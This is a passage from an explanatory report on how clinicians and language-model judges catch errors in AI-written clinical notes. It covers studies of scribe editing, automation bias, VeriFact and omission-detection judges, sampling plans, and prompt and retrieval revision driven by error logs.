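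Physicians in the pilot also left entirely unedited 143 (14.9%) of the 960 notes for which the vendor could supply editing data. The physician may have read an unedited note and found it correct, missed an error in it, or not read it at all. Edits are just as hard to interpret. About 85% of notes were edited, but physicians noticed errors in only 32%, so if the samples behind these figures were similar, at least half of all notes had edits made for other reasons. Individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, a range that probably reflects personal style more than the scribe's accuracy. The difficulty of interpreting edits also matters to developers who want to train models on them.

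The pilot's team suggests watching for changes in the share of unedited notes as a sign that physicians are becoming less vigilant. A rise could also mean that the scribe has improved, so a hospital would need to check a sample of the unedited notes against their recordings.

Surveys that ask doctors how often they find errors also leave out the errors they miss. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. While 41% corrected nearly every document, 16% corrected 10% or fewer. A doctor who rarely corrects anything may have a good scribe or may not be checking the drafts for errors.

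### Why errors get through

**Trust in the draft.** Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Reading an image is a different task from checking a note, and trust in AI can't easily explain the New York result, because the residents did not know which texts came from a model, although some may have recognised the style.

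**Fluent wording.** Raka and colleagues argue that writing a note forces a doctor to select and connect facts, while reading a polished one encourages the doctor to accept it quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the effect of fluent language plausible but found no study that tested it directly. By contrast, O´Kane and colleagues report that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by older speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors often produce nonsensical sentences, which are probably easier to spot than a smooth sentence with the wrong drug in it.

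In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, editing 20 notes a day would take an hour and a half, so a doctor who wants an AI scribe to save time has a reason to read faster.

Doctors who can't replay the recording of a visit can't resolve doubts about what the patient said. But access to the source isn't enough, since the clinicians in *CARE* had the source document beside them and still missed half of the omissions.

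An experiment could separate these causes by giving reviewers the same planted errors and randomly varying the time allowed, access to the source and whether they are told that a model wrote the draft. None of the studies described here did this.

### Test errors, links and second readers

Raka and colleagues propose planted errors as a training exercise. After a simulated visit, trainees correct a note with known errors, starting with one simple type and moving on to subtler ones. They also estimate how many errors they caught and compare that with the actual number. A hospital could use this exercise to measure reviewers' sensitivity, the share of errors they catch, but it would need many errors. A doctor who catches four out of ten could have a true sensitivity anywhere from about 17% to 69%, so results from small tests are better pooled across a department. People also read more carefully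 when they know they are being tested. Planting errors in live notes would avoid this, but the software would have to remove any that the doctor missed before the note entered the record.

Links from a draft to its sources let a reader check a statement without searching the record. After the New York study, the hospital and Epic added citations from each fact in a draft to the clinical note behind it, but Small and colleagues do not report whether residents then caught more errors. Links help more with hallucinations than with omissions, because an omitted fact has no sentence in the draft to link from. To find omissions, reviewers need marks in the source record that show what the draft leaves out.

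A second reader catches some of the errors the first missed, but fewer than expected from the earlier figures for independent reviewers, because readers tend to miss the same subtle errors. A second reader who wasn't at the visit also needs the recording or transcript, and time to use it. A clinic that can't do this for every note could limit the second review to the medicines and the plan, where a mistake is most likely to change treatment.

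Software can help clinicians find omissions by highlighting source sentences that look important and seem to be missing from the summary. When Bedi and colleagues tested such a system, clinicians' own detection of omissions rose from 50.4% to 60.3% without extra review time. Clinicians and the software together found 79.0%, so clinicians apparently passed over some omissions that the software had highlighted. The highlights are less selective in long records. The software marked 29% of the source sentences for visit transcripts but 62% for hospital stays, which leaves the clinician with most of the record to reread.

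## Language models as reviewers

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score a document or find errors in it. Liu used one to score the teaching cases, and Fox and colleagues used three to count the errors of commercial scribes. A judge can read every document a hospital produces, which no team of clinicians could do, but its reviews are useful only if they resemble those of careful clinicians. Researchers test this by having a judge and clinicians review the same documents.

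### Scoring summaries with a rubric

The Wisconsin team that developed the PDSQI-9, again with staff of Epic, built a judge to apply it. As Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, describe, the prompt contains:

- the patient's notes
- the AI summary
- the specialty of the doctor who will read the summary
- the instrument, with a definition of every score

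The judge returns one score per item in a fixed format that other software can read. The best version of the prompt also included five physician-scored examples. Examples do not always help. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, notes that they made GPT-4o a worse judge.

Physicians had already scored 200 summaries for the original PDSQI-9 study, and the team used 160 for development and 40 for the test. Each judge scored each test summary seven times, and the team compared the judge's median score with the median of the seven physicians. OpenAI's o3-mini came closest to the physicians, with an ICC of 0.818 (interval 0.772 to 0.854). One evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, while a physician needed about ten minutes.

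The ICC of 0.818 is the reliability of the average of the judge's median and the physicians' median. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the agreement between the two medians is about 0.69, close to the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.677 that the team also reports. The ICC measures consistency, so it does not reflect the judge's leniency. The judge's scores typically matched the physicians' or were one point higher, so a hospital that required a 4 from the judge for accuracy would pass some summaries that physicians would fail. The deliberately bad summaries in the set probably also raised the ICC.

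The team also replaced one physician with the judge, or added the judge as an eighth rater, and the ICC among the raters did not change significantly. This is weak evidence that the judge is as good as a physician, because one rater in seven has little influence on the ICC. On a second task, rating lists of a patient's diagnoses, the judge's ICC was 0.710.

### The ceiling that clinicians set

Disagreement among clinicians limits how closely any judge can match them. One physician's accuracy scores on the PDSQI-9 have a reliability of about 0.43. Even a perfect judge, which always gave the average score of a very large panel of physicians, would therefore correlate with a single physician at only √0.43, or 0.66. The average of seven physicians has a reliability of 0.84, which raises this limit to √0.84, or 0.92. A correlation of 0.6 would be close to the best possible result against one physician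 but a poor one against a panel of seven.

A panel of experts is a better reference than a single expert, but comparing a model judge with a panel can make the model look better than a human judge. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of summaries of cancer research, agreement between the human experts was between 0.36 and 0.43. A panel of five models agreed with the panel of experts at a kappa of 0.67 when at least four models had to accept a claim. Part of that difference arises because a panel's verdict is steadier than one expert's.

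A fairer test compares the model and a single clinician with the same panel of physicians, as *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* does. Clinicians listed the key facts of hospital stays, and several models voted on whether a summary included each one. The models' agreement with the majority vote of seven physicians had a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert.

### Checking statements against the patient's record

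Some judges answer a narrower question, which is whether the patient's record supports a particular statement. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system of this kind from Stanford:

1. A language model splits the document into simple statements.
2. It splits the notes in the patient's record into facts in the same way.
3. For each statement, software retrieves up to 50 facts that are close to it in meaning or wording.
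4. The model compares the statement with these facts, answers "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

One AI-written summary gave septic shock as the reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube. The nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason, so VeriFact marked the statement as not supported.

The VeriFact study tested its system on 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 hospital stays, half of them written by doctors and half by a model. Three clinicians judged each statement, and their majority vote became the reference. The judging took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement.

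According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), the version of VeriFact published in the journal NEJM AI reached 93.2% agreement with clinicians' judgements, while the clinicians' best agreement with one another was 88.5%. The two figures are not comparable because the first measures agreement with the clinicians' combined verdict, which contains fewer mistakes than any one clinician's, and the second measures agreement between two clinicians.

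A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that every question has two answers and that clinicians make mistakes independently and equally often. If two of them agree 88.5% of the time, each is right about 94% of the time, and a fourth clinician would match the majority of the other three about 93% of the time. The team's earlier preprint allows the same calculation for two ways of splitting AI-written summaries:

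| Unit | Two clinicians agree | Estimate for a fourth clinician against the majority | VeriFact against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 93% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 90% | 92.7% |

By this estimate, VeriFact was somewhat worse than a clinician on single claims and somewhat better on sentences. These figures come from the best of 72 combinations of settings, all scored on the same documents. The evidence supports the claim that VeriFact is about as good as one clinician at this task, but not that it is better.

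Easy cases also raise the agreement. The record supported most statements in the AI-written summaries, and clinicians usually agreed about those. When at least one of the three clinicians answered "not supported", pairs of them agreed only about a third of the time. In a two-to-one split, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so all three can rarely have agreed that a statement was unsupported. A checker is meant to find these statements, and the reference answer for many of them depends on a single vote.

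VeriFact's answers could depend on the order of the evidence. One statement attributed a patient's confusion to taking a sleeping pill instead of methadone. When seven facts were sorted by relevance, the model labeled the statement "not supported" because the notes pointed to an infection, but it changed the label to "supported" when the same facts were sorted by date.

VeriFact also treats the record as true and complete. If a doctor copied an outdated diagnosis into a note, VeriFact will accept a summary that repeats it. Agreement on the doctors' own summaries was only about 79%, even after the team merged the two negative answers, partly because the doctors knew things that weren't in the available notes. Agreement could fall similarly when a clinician adds such knowledge to an AI draft. VeriFact checks only what a document contains, so it can't find omissions.

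### A checker for replies to patients

Chen and colleagues at Stanford, who developed the 59 error codes for patient messages, gave their judge a harder task. It first decides whether a draft reply contains any error and, if so, chooses the codes that apply. They ran one version with the patient's message, the draft and information from the patient's record, and another that also included up to five similar messages from the archive with the replies clinicians had sent. Where possible, these examples came from the same physician, department and specialty, to show the judge how that clinic answers such questions.

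One physician labelled errors in 100 drafts, and the team treated those labels as correct:

| | Without past replies | With past replies |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with exactly the physician's codes | 33% | 50% |
| Precision | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| Sensitivity | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| F1 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

F1 combines precision and sensitivity in a single figure:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

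The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high, and correct text that the judge leaves unmarked does not raise it. In the better version, the judge assigned 134 codes, of which 59 matched the physician's, and missed 43 of the physician's codes. The 50% exact agreement includes drafts in which neither the judge nor the physician found errors. The physician found errors in 57 drafts and the judge in 36, so the judge must have passed at least 21 drafts in which the physician found errors.

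A clinic can't use a judge this inaccurate to block replies automatically or to declare the unflagged ones safe, but it could use one to decide which drafts a person should look at first or to compare large groups of drafts. Chen and colleagues ran the better version on 1,570 drafts and found 0.27 errors per draft among those clinicians had used and 0.69 among those they had discarded. The judge's mistakes affect both numbers but probably don't explain the whole difference.

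Only one physician served as the reference, so it is unclear how close 50% is to the best achievable result. A second physician might have matched the first no more often. Flagged drafts also made up 36% of the sample, compared with 20% of ordinary traffic. In real use, errors in unflagged drafts would therefore be a larger share of the total, and the judge's sensitivity would probably be lower than 0.58.

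### Five hundred notes with one known error

Language model judges can be good at finding errors in a note but almost useless at noticing what it leaves out. Fox and colleagues tested this in August 2026, in the companion paper to their scribe audit. They work at Composo, which develops evaluation tools, and the method they recommend is their own. They have released the notes they built, their prompts and the judges' verdicts.

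The team built 500 pairs of notes. Each pair had a clean note, checked against a list of facts from the consultation's transcript, and a copy with one known error. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in 202. The main results come from 495 of the pairs.

The team then built eight judges, all using the same OpenAI model, by combining three two-way choices. The prompt covered only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing. The judge gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. It answered once, or eight times with the answers combined.

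The team's main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting half. A judge that guesses scores 0.50. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Two of the designs showed the same gap when rerun with a Google model, scoring at least 0.95 on additions and alterations and at most 0.68 on omissions.

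In a clinic, the judge has only one note, with no clean version to compare it with. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes. The yes-or-no judges that also looked for missing content flagged about 40% of notes with omissions, but also a third of clean ones. The Google model did better, flagging 19% to 21% of notes with omissions and under 4% of clean ones, so how well a judge separates the two depends on the model.

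The team tried the usual ways of improving a judge:

- **Rewording.** Composo's own judge had an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting it did not help. Replacing it with an order to report omissions raised paired discrimination from 0.52 to 0.56.
- **Voting.** Combining eight answers raised it by 0.04 on average.
- **Prompt optimisation.** A program rewrote the prompts repeatedly and kept the versions that scored better. On consultations the program had not seen, its best versions were no better than the originals.

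None of these produced a judge that could flag omissions without also flagging too many complete notes.

Omissions are probably harder for the judge to catch because they leave nothing in the note to check. The judge can check "non-smoker" in the ramipril note against the transcript, but if the note leaves out the penicillin rash, no sentence prompts the judge to look for it. The physicians who reviewed replies with planted errors did not have this weakness.

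### Turning absence into a list of checks

The remedy replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of questions about specific facts. The team's pipeline works as follows:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second step removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest for severity, using the rubric described earlier.
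3. The judge checks whether the note contains each fact.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

For the ramipril consultation, the list would include the rash, and the judge would have to answer whether the note records it. But when the team averaged the judge's answers into a score, clean notes scored 95.3% and notes with an omission scored 92.9%. This difference was too small to be useful, because one missing allergy hardly changes an average over 38 facts.

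A second method uses a single prompt that tells the model to list the facts and then check them, and it lets the model reason at length. The optimisation program wrote this prompt during the earlier search, in which the model could not reason at length and the prompt failed.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | Cost per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 |
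| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.05 |

If 150 of every 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, about the share in the scribe audit, the pipeline would flag 37 of them, along with 23 complete notes. The single prompt would flag 55 faulty notes and 53 complete ones. The pipeline names the missing fact, so a clinician can check it in seconds, while the single prompt returns only a low score. The pipeline also needs a separate judge for hallucinations, because an invented fact does not remove anything from its list.

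Even these methods miss most omissions. They do worst when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged four. Whether such cases count as omissions depends on the review standard.

The team built its test notes by listing facts from transcripts, which is also how the pipeline works, so the test may favour the pipeline. In response, the team points out that a simple fact-checking method with different prompts did about as well on paired discrimination. The team's method of listing facts also recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations. A physician on the team reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judges disagreed. Without knowing which verdict came from which, the physician agreed with the pipeline every time. No independent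 clinician has checked the omissions, and Fox and colleagues call this the study's main open question.

Thresholds set on the test notes also failed on real ones. On 261 notes from the three commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 52% of notes with a confirmed omission and 22% of those the audit had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85% of the first group and 44% of the second. Some of the flags on cleared notes probably point to real omissions that the audit's strict panel had rejected. After the team reset the threshold, the single prompt's rates fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. A hospital would therefore have to set its own threshold with notes from its own scribe.

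### Screening everything and checking samples

The main argument for language-model judges is that they can review far more notes than physicians can. At ten minutes each, 1,000 notes would take physicians 167 hours to review, whereas a judge would cost $50 at the price Croxford reports. Clinicians also miss many errors when they sign notes, so a judge that catches only a quarter of the omissions can still find some that nobody else would. The usual proposal is that judges screen every document and experts check a sample of the results.

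If experts check only what the judge flags, they will miss the errors it misses, and their error log would suggest that omissions are rare. Adding more judges doesn't solve this if they miss the same errors. In one of Croxford's experiments, several copies of o3-mini discussed each summary. Two of them gave one summary a 5 for organisation, and the group adopted that score, although the physicians' median was 3. A single copy working alone had also given it a 3 because one statement was out of order.

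A related worry is that a judge may share misunderstandings with a writing model from the same developer. If one model reads a German package size as "three times a day", a closely related judge may read it the same way. Croxford and colleagues found no favouritism when GPT-4o judged its own summaries. It scored them more harshly than Mixtral, a model from another company, but a strict judge can still share the writer's misunderstandings. The first version of VeriFact used a single model, Llama 3.1 70B, to write the summaries, split them into statements and judge them. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, have since published verdicts from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models on the same statements, so researchers can now compare judges from different developers.

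A sampling plan can deal with some of these problems. For a scribe that produces 1,000 notes a week, it might look like this:

1. One judge checks every note for hallucinations, and another checks it against a list of facts from the transcript. Both come from a different developer than the scribe's model.
2. Experts review every flagged note, say 60, and 100 notes drawn at random from the other 940. The notes arrive mixed together, so the experts don't know which ones the judges flagged.
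3. The experts have the recording as well as the transcript, because a judge can't find what speech recognition lost.
4. A second expert independently reviews 30 of the notes, which shows how far the experts agree and so how well a judge could do.
5. The team repeats the exercise whenever the scribe, a judge or the note template changes.

Suppose the experts confirm errors in 36 of the 60 flagged notes and find errors in 12 of the 100 unflagged notes they review. About 113 of the 940 unflagged notes then contain errors, so the judges caught 36 of about 149 faulty notes, a sensitivity of 24%. This estimate is rough because 12 in 100 is compatible with a true rate between 7% and 20%, which puts the sensitivity between 16% and 35%. The 190 reviews take about 32 hours, a fifth of the time needed to review all 1,000 notes once.

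The experts miss errors too, so the true sensitivity is probably lower still. A sample of 100 is also likely to miss rare errors. The team could plant the most dangerous kinds of error, such as a reversed drug instruction or a missing allergy, to test both the judges and the experts.

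## Using an error log to change prompts and knowledge bases

The most common fault in Liu's 35 teaching cases, found in 23 of them, was that notes on therapy sessions did not say which of the pupil's numbered goals each session addressed. Liu suggests a prompt that explicitly requires goal numbers, but both prompts that Liu prints already require them. The long prompt for commercial models asks for the goal number in each session note, the short prompt for open-source models contains the line "Reference goal numbers", and both include a separate output field for the goal.

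Repeating the instruction may therefore achieve little. If the models ignored it, software could check the field and send back any case where it is empty. But the scoring model that reported the fault may have searched the text of the notes and overlooked the field. One of the two cases that Liu prints in full has a goal number in that field for every session. If the scoring model was wrong, the developer should fix it and leave the prompt alone.

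The log should also give each error's rate among the cases where it could occur. Liu reports that the background left out one of the pupil's disorders in six of 35 cases (17%). This error can occur only when a pupil has more than one disorder, and there were at most 15 such cases, so the rate among them was at least 40%.

### From a logged error to a tested change

A feedback loop turns logged errors into a change to the system and then measures whether the change helped:

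1. **Log.** Reviewers record each error with its category and severity. The software saves everything that went into the document: the source record, the exact prompt, the retrieved passages and the model version.
2. **Group.** The developer groups similar errors, counts the documents affected, and chooses a group that is frequent or dangerous.
3. **Find the cause.** The developer traces several errors from the group back through the saved material.
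4. **Change one thing.** *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians, likewise advises fixing one deficiency per revision. If two changes go in together, a helpful one can hide a harmful one.
5. **Re-test.** The new version writes documents from the same source records, and reviewers judge them without knowing which version wrote which. They then do the same with held-out cases, which nobody looked at while choosing the change.
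6. **Release.** The new version gets a number, and the team keeps the old one so that it can go back.
7. **Monitor.** Reviewers check samples of live documents, including for errors that were rare before the change.

### Finding the cause

Suppose that a system writes letters to patients about their new medicines, using a knowledge base of drug guidance. A reviewer notices that a letter about losartan doesn't warn the patient about potassium supplements, which can be dangerous with that drug. The category "omission" doesn't tell the developer what to change, but the saved material does:

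| What the developer finds | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript names a different drug because speech recognition misheard the doctor | Faulty source record | Better recording or speech recognition, or a correction to the record |
| The knowledge base says nothing about potassium | Missing passage | Add the guidance |
| The knowledge base has the warning, but the software did not select it | Passage not retrieved | Change the search request, the length of the passages or the number retrieved |
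| The software put the warning in the prompt, but the letter lacks it | Passage ignored | Remove irrelevant passages, or check the letter for required warnings |
| The prompt doesn't ask for warnings, or asks for "only the essentials" | Unclear prompt | Rewrite the instruction |

A developer who can't tell whether the search or the model caused the error can paste the right passage into the prompt by hand and generate the letter several times. If the warning now appears, the search caused the error. If it doesn't, improving the search won't help.

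This tracing is much easier if the system shows where each statement came from. *From archive to resource* (2026) describes how the drug companies Bayer and Roche used language models to extract data from old study reports. The software returned each value with its source text, page and section. Curators could then see when the model had read the wrong part of the report. In some of these cases the model could not have found the name of the test facility, because an earlier processing step had removed the title page it was on.

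Errors can also come from a passage that was retrieved but badly written. *Expertise Is What We Want* (2025) describes a system that answers set questions about patients with breast or colon cancer. A clinician changed 2.1% of its answers, and 23.0% of the valid corrections arose from ambiguity in the knowledge base. One question in it was whether the cancer was "advanced disease (stage III)", and a model could also answer yes for stage IV. The model had followed the entry, so the entry needed rewriting.

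Unclear prompts often lack instructions for missing information. In *From Chaos to Clarity* (2026), an expert on blood-thinning drugs reviewed data that a model had extracted from 50 articles, and the team added a "None/NA" option for outcomes that a study had not measured. Without such an option, a model has to leave a blank or guess.

Telling the model that something is important is a weaker remedy. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) added the names of the seven most critical fields to a prompt for extracting data from ultrasound reports. Average accuracy rose only from 87.0% to 88.8%, with a standard deviation of more than six points.

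A prompt that works for one model can also fail with another. Liu first gave the 493-line prompt to all the models. The small ones, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5-7B, returned cases without backgrounds, goals or test results, although the software had retrieved the right passages. Liu wrote the 281-line version for them, and in the study every case was structurally complete. Liu doesn't report how often the long prompt failed, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

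Shortening the prompt gave Liu complete cases, but it may have removed the line that would have prevented one mistake. The long prompt lists suitable tests for each type of disorder, including one for the social use of language. The short one, as printed, specifies only "appropriate standardized tests". Qwen received the short prompt and wrote the case in which a pupil with a social language difficulty took a pronunciation test. Liu also now has to make any later correction in both prompts.

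### Eighteen experiments on one scribe

Asgari and colleagues published the fullest account of a team working through this loop on clinical notes. They used one version of GPT-4 and scored nearly all their prompts and workflows on the same 25 mock consultations. Their rule was to change one setting at a time from a baseline. These are the error counts for the main comparisons:

| Experiment | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
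|---|---|---|---|
| 3: prompt with separate instructions, template and style | 4 major, 5 minor | 24 | 114 |
| 8: new template and longer style rules | 1 major | 10 | 74 |
| 5: list of facts extracted before writing | 25 major, 29 minor | 47 | 188 |
| 6: output in fixed fields for the electronic record | 4 | 61 | 130 |
| 11: fixed fields, style rules and set headings | 3, of which 2 major | 0 | 54 |

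The prompt for experiment 3 included a warning that every decision was "life or death". The prompt for experiment 8 dropped that warning, along with the instruction not to link causes to conditions unless the physician did. It replaced the template with the common four-part order of a medical note: what the patient reports, what the doctor finds, the assessment and the plan. It told the model to leave out empty sections and to give a problem's status as unknown if nobody mentioned it. The style rules grew from three to ten. The new rules required all important negative findings, exact quantities, medicines in a set format, and a statement of whether the patient had drug allergies.

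Several of these rules address omissions directly. The allergy rule, for example, would probably have kept the penicillin rash in the ramipril note. But so much changed between experiments 3 and 8 that comparing them can't show which rules helped. Some may have worked against each other, since the list includes instructions to be both "ultra-concise" and "highly detailed".

Experiments 6, 9, 10 and 11 produced notes in fixed fields. Experiment 9 added nearly the same style rules. The printed prompts for experiments 9 and 10 are practically identical, so the experiments probably differed in how the fields were defined. Experiment 11 told the model to focus on the complaints that brought the patient to the doctor and allowed only four headings. Major omissions fell from 61 to 0 over the series.

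Even a sensible prompt change needs testing, because it can make the notes worse. In experiment 5, the model first broke the transcript down into short facts and then wrote the note from them, with the aim of organising the clinical details precisely. Major hallucinations rose from 4 in experiment 3 to 25, and major omissions nearly doubled. A likely reason is that the list separated the facts from their context. For example, "ramipril" in a list of medicines doesn't show that the doctor has just stopped it. The model also couldn't include a fact that was missing from the list. The team considered the result so poor that it did not grade the harm. A new template method in experiment 16 also increased major hallucinations compared with experiment 8.

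In experiment 17, clinicians wrote the notes from transcripts. Reviewers found slightly more hallucinations in these notes than in the model's, but fewer omissions. Such a comparison gives developers a target other than zero errors.

### Chance and the choice of the best version

The team describes the change from 4 major hallucinations to 1 as a 75% reduction. If the two prompts were equally good, each of the five hallucinations would be equally likely to come from either one. A split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would then happen 12 times in 32, a two-sided p-value of about 0.4. The fall is therefore compatible with chance.

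The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is harder to explain that way (p ≈ 0.02). That p-value assumes the omissions are independent, which they probably aren't, because several omitted sentences can concern one fact. If the omissions came in threes, the comparison would be roughly 8 against 3, and p would be about 0.23. The team could avoid this problem by comparing the two notes for each consultation and counting how often the new one was better.

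The more versions a team tries, the more likely it is that one scores best by chance. Suppose ten equally good prompts each produce an average of 4 major hallucinations per 25 notes. The chance that at least one of them scores 1 or 0 is about 62%. A developer who picks that prompt will report a reduction of at least 75% that will probably disappear with the next 25 notes.

A developer can also unintentionally tune a prompt to particular notes, because a rule written in response to one consultation will fix the note for that consultation whether or not it helps with others. For this reason, *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on mental health notes, tells developers never to test refinements on the final evaluation data. The collection Asgari and colleagues drew on has 57 consultations, so 32 were available as held-out cases. A fresh sample of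 100 notes per version would have tested the hallucination result properly. If the rates stayed the same, the counts would be 16 and 4, with a p-value of about 0.01. Reviewing both versions would have cost about £2,000 at £5 per note for each of two doctors, plus the time of the senior clinicians.

Held-out cases no longer provide an independent test once a developer uses them to choose between versions. In the project at Bayer and Roche, the team continued its cycle of checking and prompt refinement on the reports it had labelled as its test set. The system's accuracy on those reports is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones.

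Fatehi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR*, tested successive prompts on a development set and the final system on a larger evaluation set. The system writes artificial notes from coded records, and language models decide whether each note passes. On the development set of 155 visits by ten patients, the pass rates for four successive prompts were 88.4%, 83.9%, 91.6% and 94.2%, so the second prompt did worse than the first. The final system's pass rate was 91.4% on 1,485 visits by 100 patients. The drop from 94.2% could come from tuning on a small set, though the larger set may also have been harder. The models that scored the notes also sent them back for revision, so the pass rate measures how often the notes met those models' criteria, and clinicians might judge them differently.

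### Four prompts for intensive care

In intensive care, a whole team discusses each patient on a noisy ward, which is a harder task for an AI scribe than a consultation between two people. Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, adapted a prompt to this setting with an error log. Two physicians listed about 100 items that a note of one simulated round should contain and marked each as correct, partly correct, missing or invented. The errors then determined the next version of the prompt. The scores here are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that round:

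| Version | Change | Reason | Correct | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Template by intensive care doctors | First draft | 57% | 32% |
| 2 | Order to review the transcript thoroughly, and clearer instructions | Omissions in the day's events and the plan | 61% | 29% |
| 3 | Required section for orders and medicines | Omissions in the plan | 74% | 17% |
| 4 | Wording adapted to Claude; orders split into new and discontinued | Choice of Claude for the next phase | 69% | 18% |

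The third version helped most and is the best example of a fix aimed at a diagnosed cause. But the simulated team ended its discussion by listing new and discontinued orders, which matched the new section of the note, so the section might help less on a ward without this habit. Verma and colleagues went ahead with version 4 although it had scored five points lower than version 3. With one round and about 100 items, that difference may be due to chance.

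Another model did worse with later versions of the prompt, scoring 66% correct with version 1, 43% with version 2 and 50% with version 3. Teams therefore need to retest a prompt tuned for one model before using it with another.

Verma and colleagues then tested version 4 on five rounds, including the one they had used for tuning, and the model again got 69% of items right. With the same prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, got 80%. Changing the model added 11 points, about as much as three rounds of work on the prompt. It also doubled the average length of the notes, from 535 to 1,094 words. Missing items fell from 21.6% to 9.3%, and invented ones rose from 1.3% to 3.9%, though not significantly. The raters knew which version they were scoring, and their initial agreement was moderate (kappa 0.58).

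### Changing what the model retrieves

Few studies use expert review to change a knowledge base or search and then re-test the system on unseen cases, and there seem to be hardly any for AI-written clinical documents. The most thorough one concerns answers to medical questions. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) listed the facts that good answers to 200 questions needed, 1,924 in total. Eighteen medical experts checked whether the software had retrieved a passage containing each fact, whether the model had cited the passage, and whether the answer included the fact.

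The software retrieved 16 passages per question, and only 21.8% of them were relevant. For 31% of the questions, none was. The experts could then compare each model's answers with and without retrieval according to where the evidence got lost:

| Passage with the needed fact | GPT-4o included the fact, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B included the fact, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
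| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

Retrieval helped only if the software found the right passage and the model used it. Otherwise the models left out facts that they had included when answering without retrieval. Irrelevant passages could also add misleading material to an answer. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the software retrieved text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included it in its reply.

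The researchers chose a remedy for each fault. To find more of the right passages, the model first reasoned about the question, and the software searched with the help of that reasoning. To remove the wrong ones, the team trained a filter on the experts' judgements of relevance. They then tested the combination on new questions. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval:

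| Test | Model | Ordinary retrieval | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| | GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| | GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| 1,278 published clinical cases | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| | GPT-4o | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| | GPT-5.4 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The remedies improved on ordinary retrieval for every model, but the strongest model did best with no retrieval. Its training data probably already covered most of what the passages contained. This result may not apply to a hospital's own policies or last month's guideline, which no model can have learned in training and which the tests did not cover. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing any retrieval system with the same model without it, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, the search or the documents change.

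The experts also re-examined a small set of the new cases. The share of relevant passages among the top eight rose from 41.7% to 53.7%, but the number of cases with no relevant passage rose from 5 to 6 out of 27. The fix had introduced a new kind of error, in which a wrong first guess misdirected the search. In one case the model first guessed parvovirus, so the software searched for parvovirus and missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

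### Corrections as rules, examples and targets

A system can store corrections and reuse them, instead of relying on someone to rewrite the prompt by hand. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about a table of 159 cancer trial records. When a question needs a fact that the table doesn't contain, such as the class of a drug, the system can write a short program to work it out. The researchers simulated expert feedback by supplying the correct answers to 299 questions, from which the system made 24 reusable programs. On 1,201 other questions, the F1 score for the derived facts rose from 77.9% to 84.9%.

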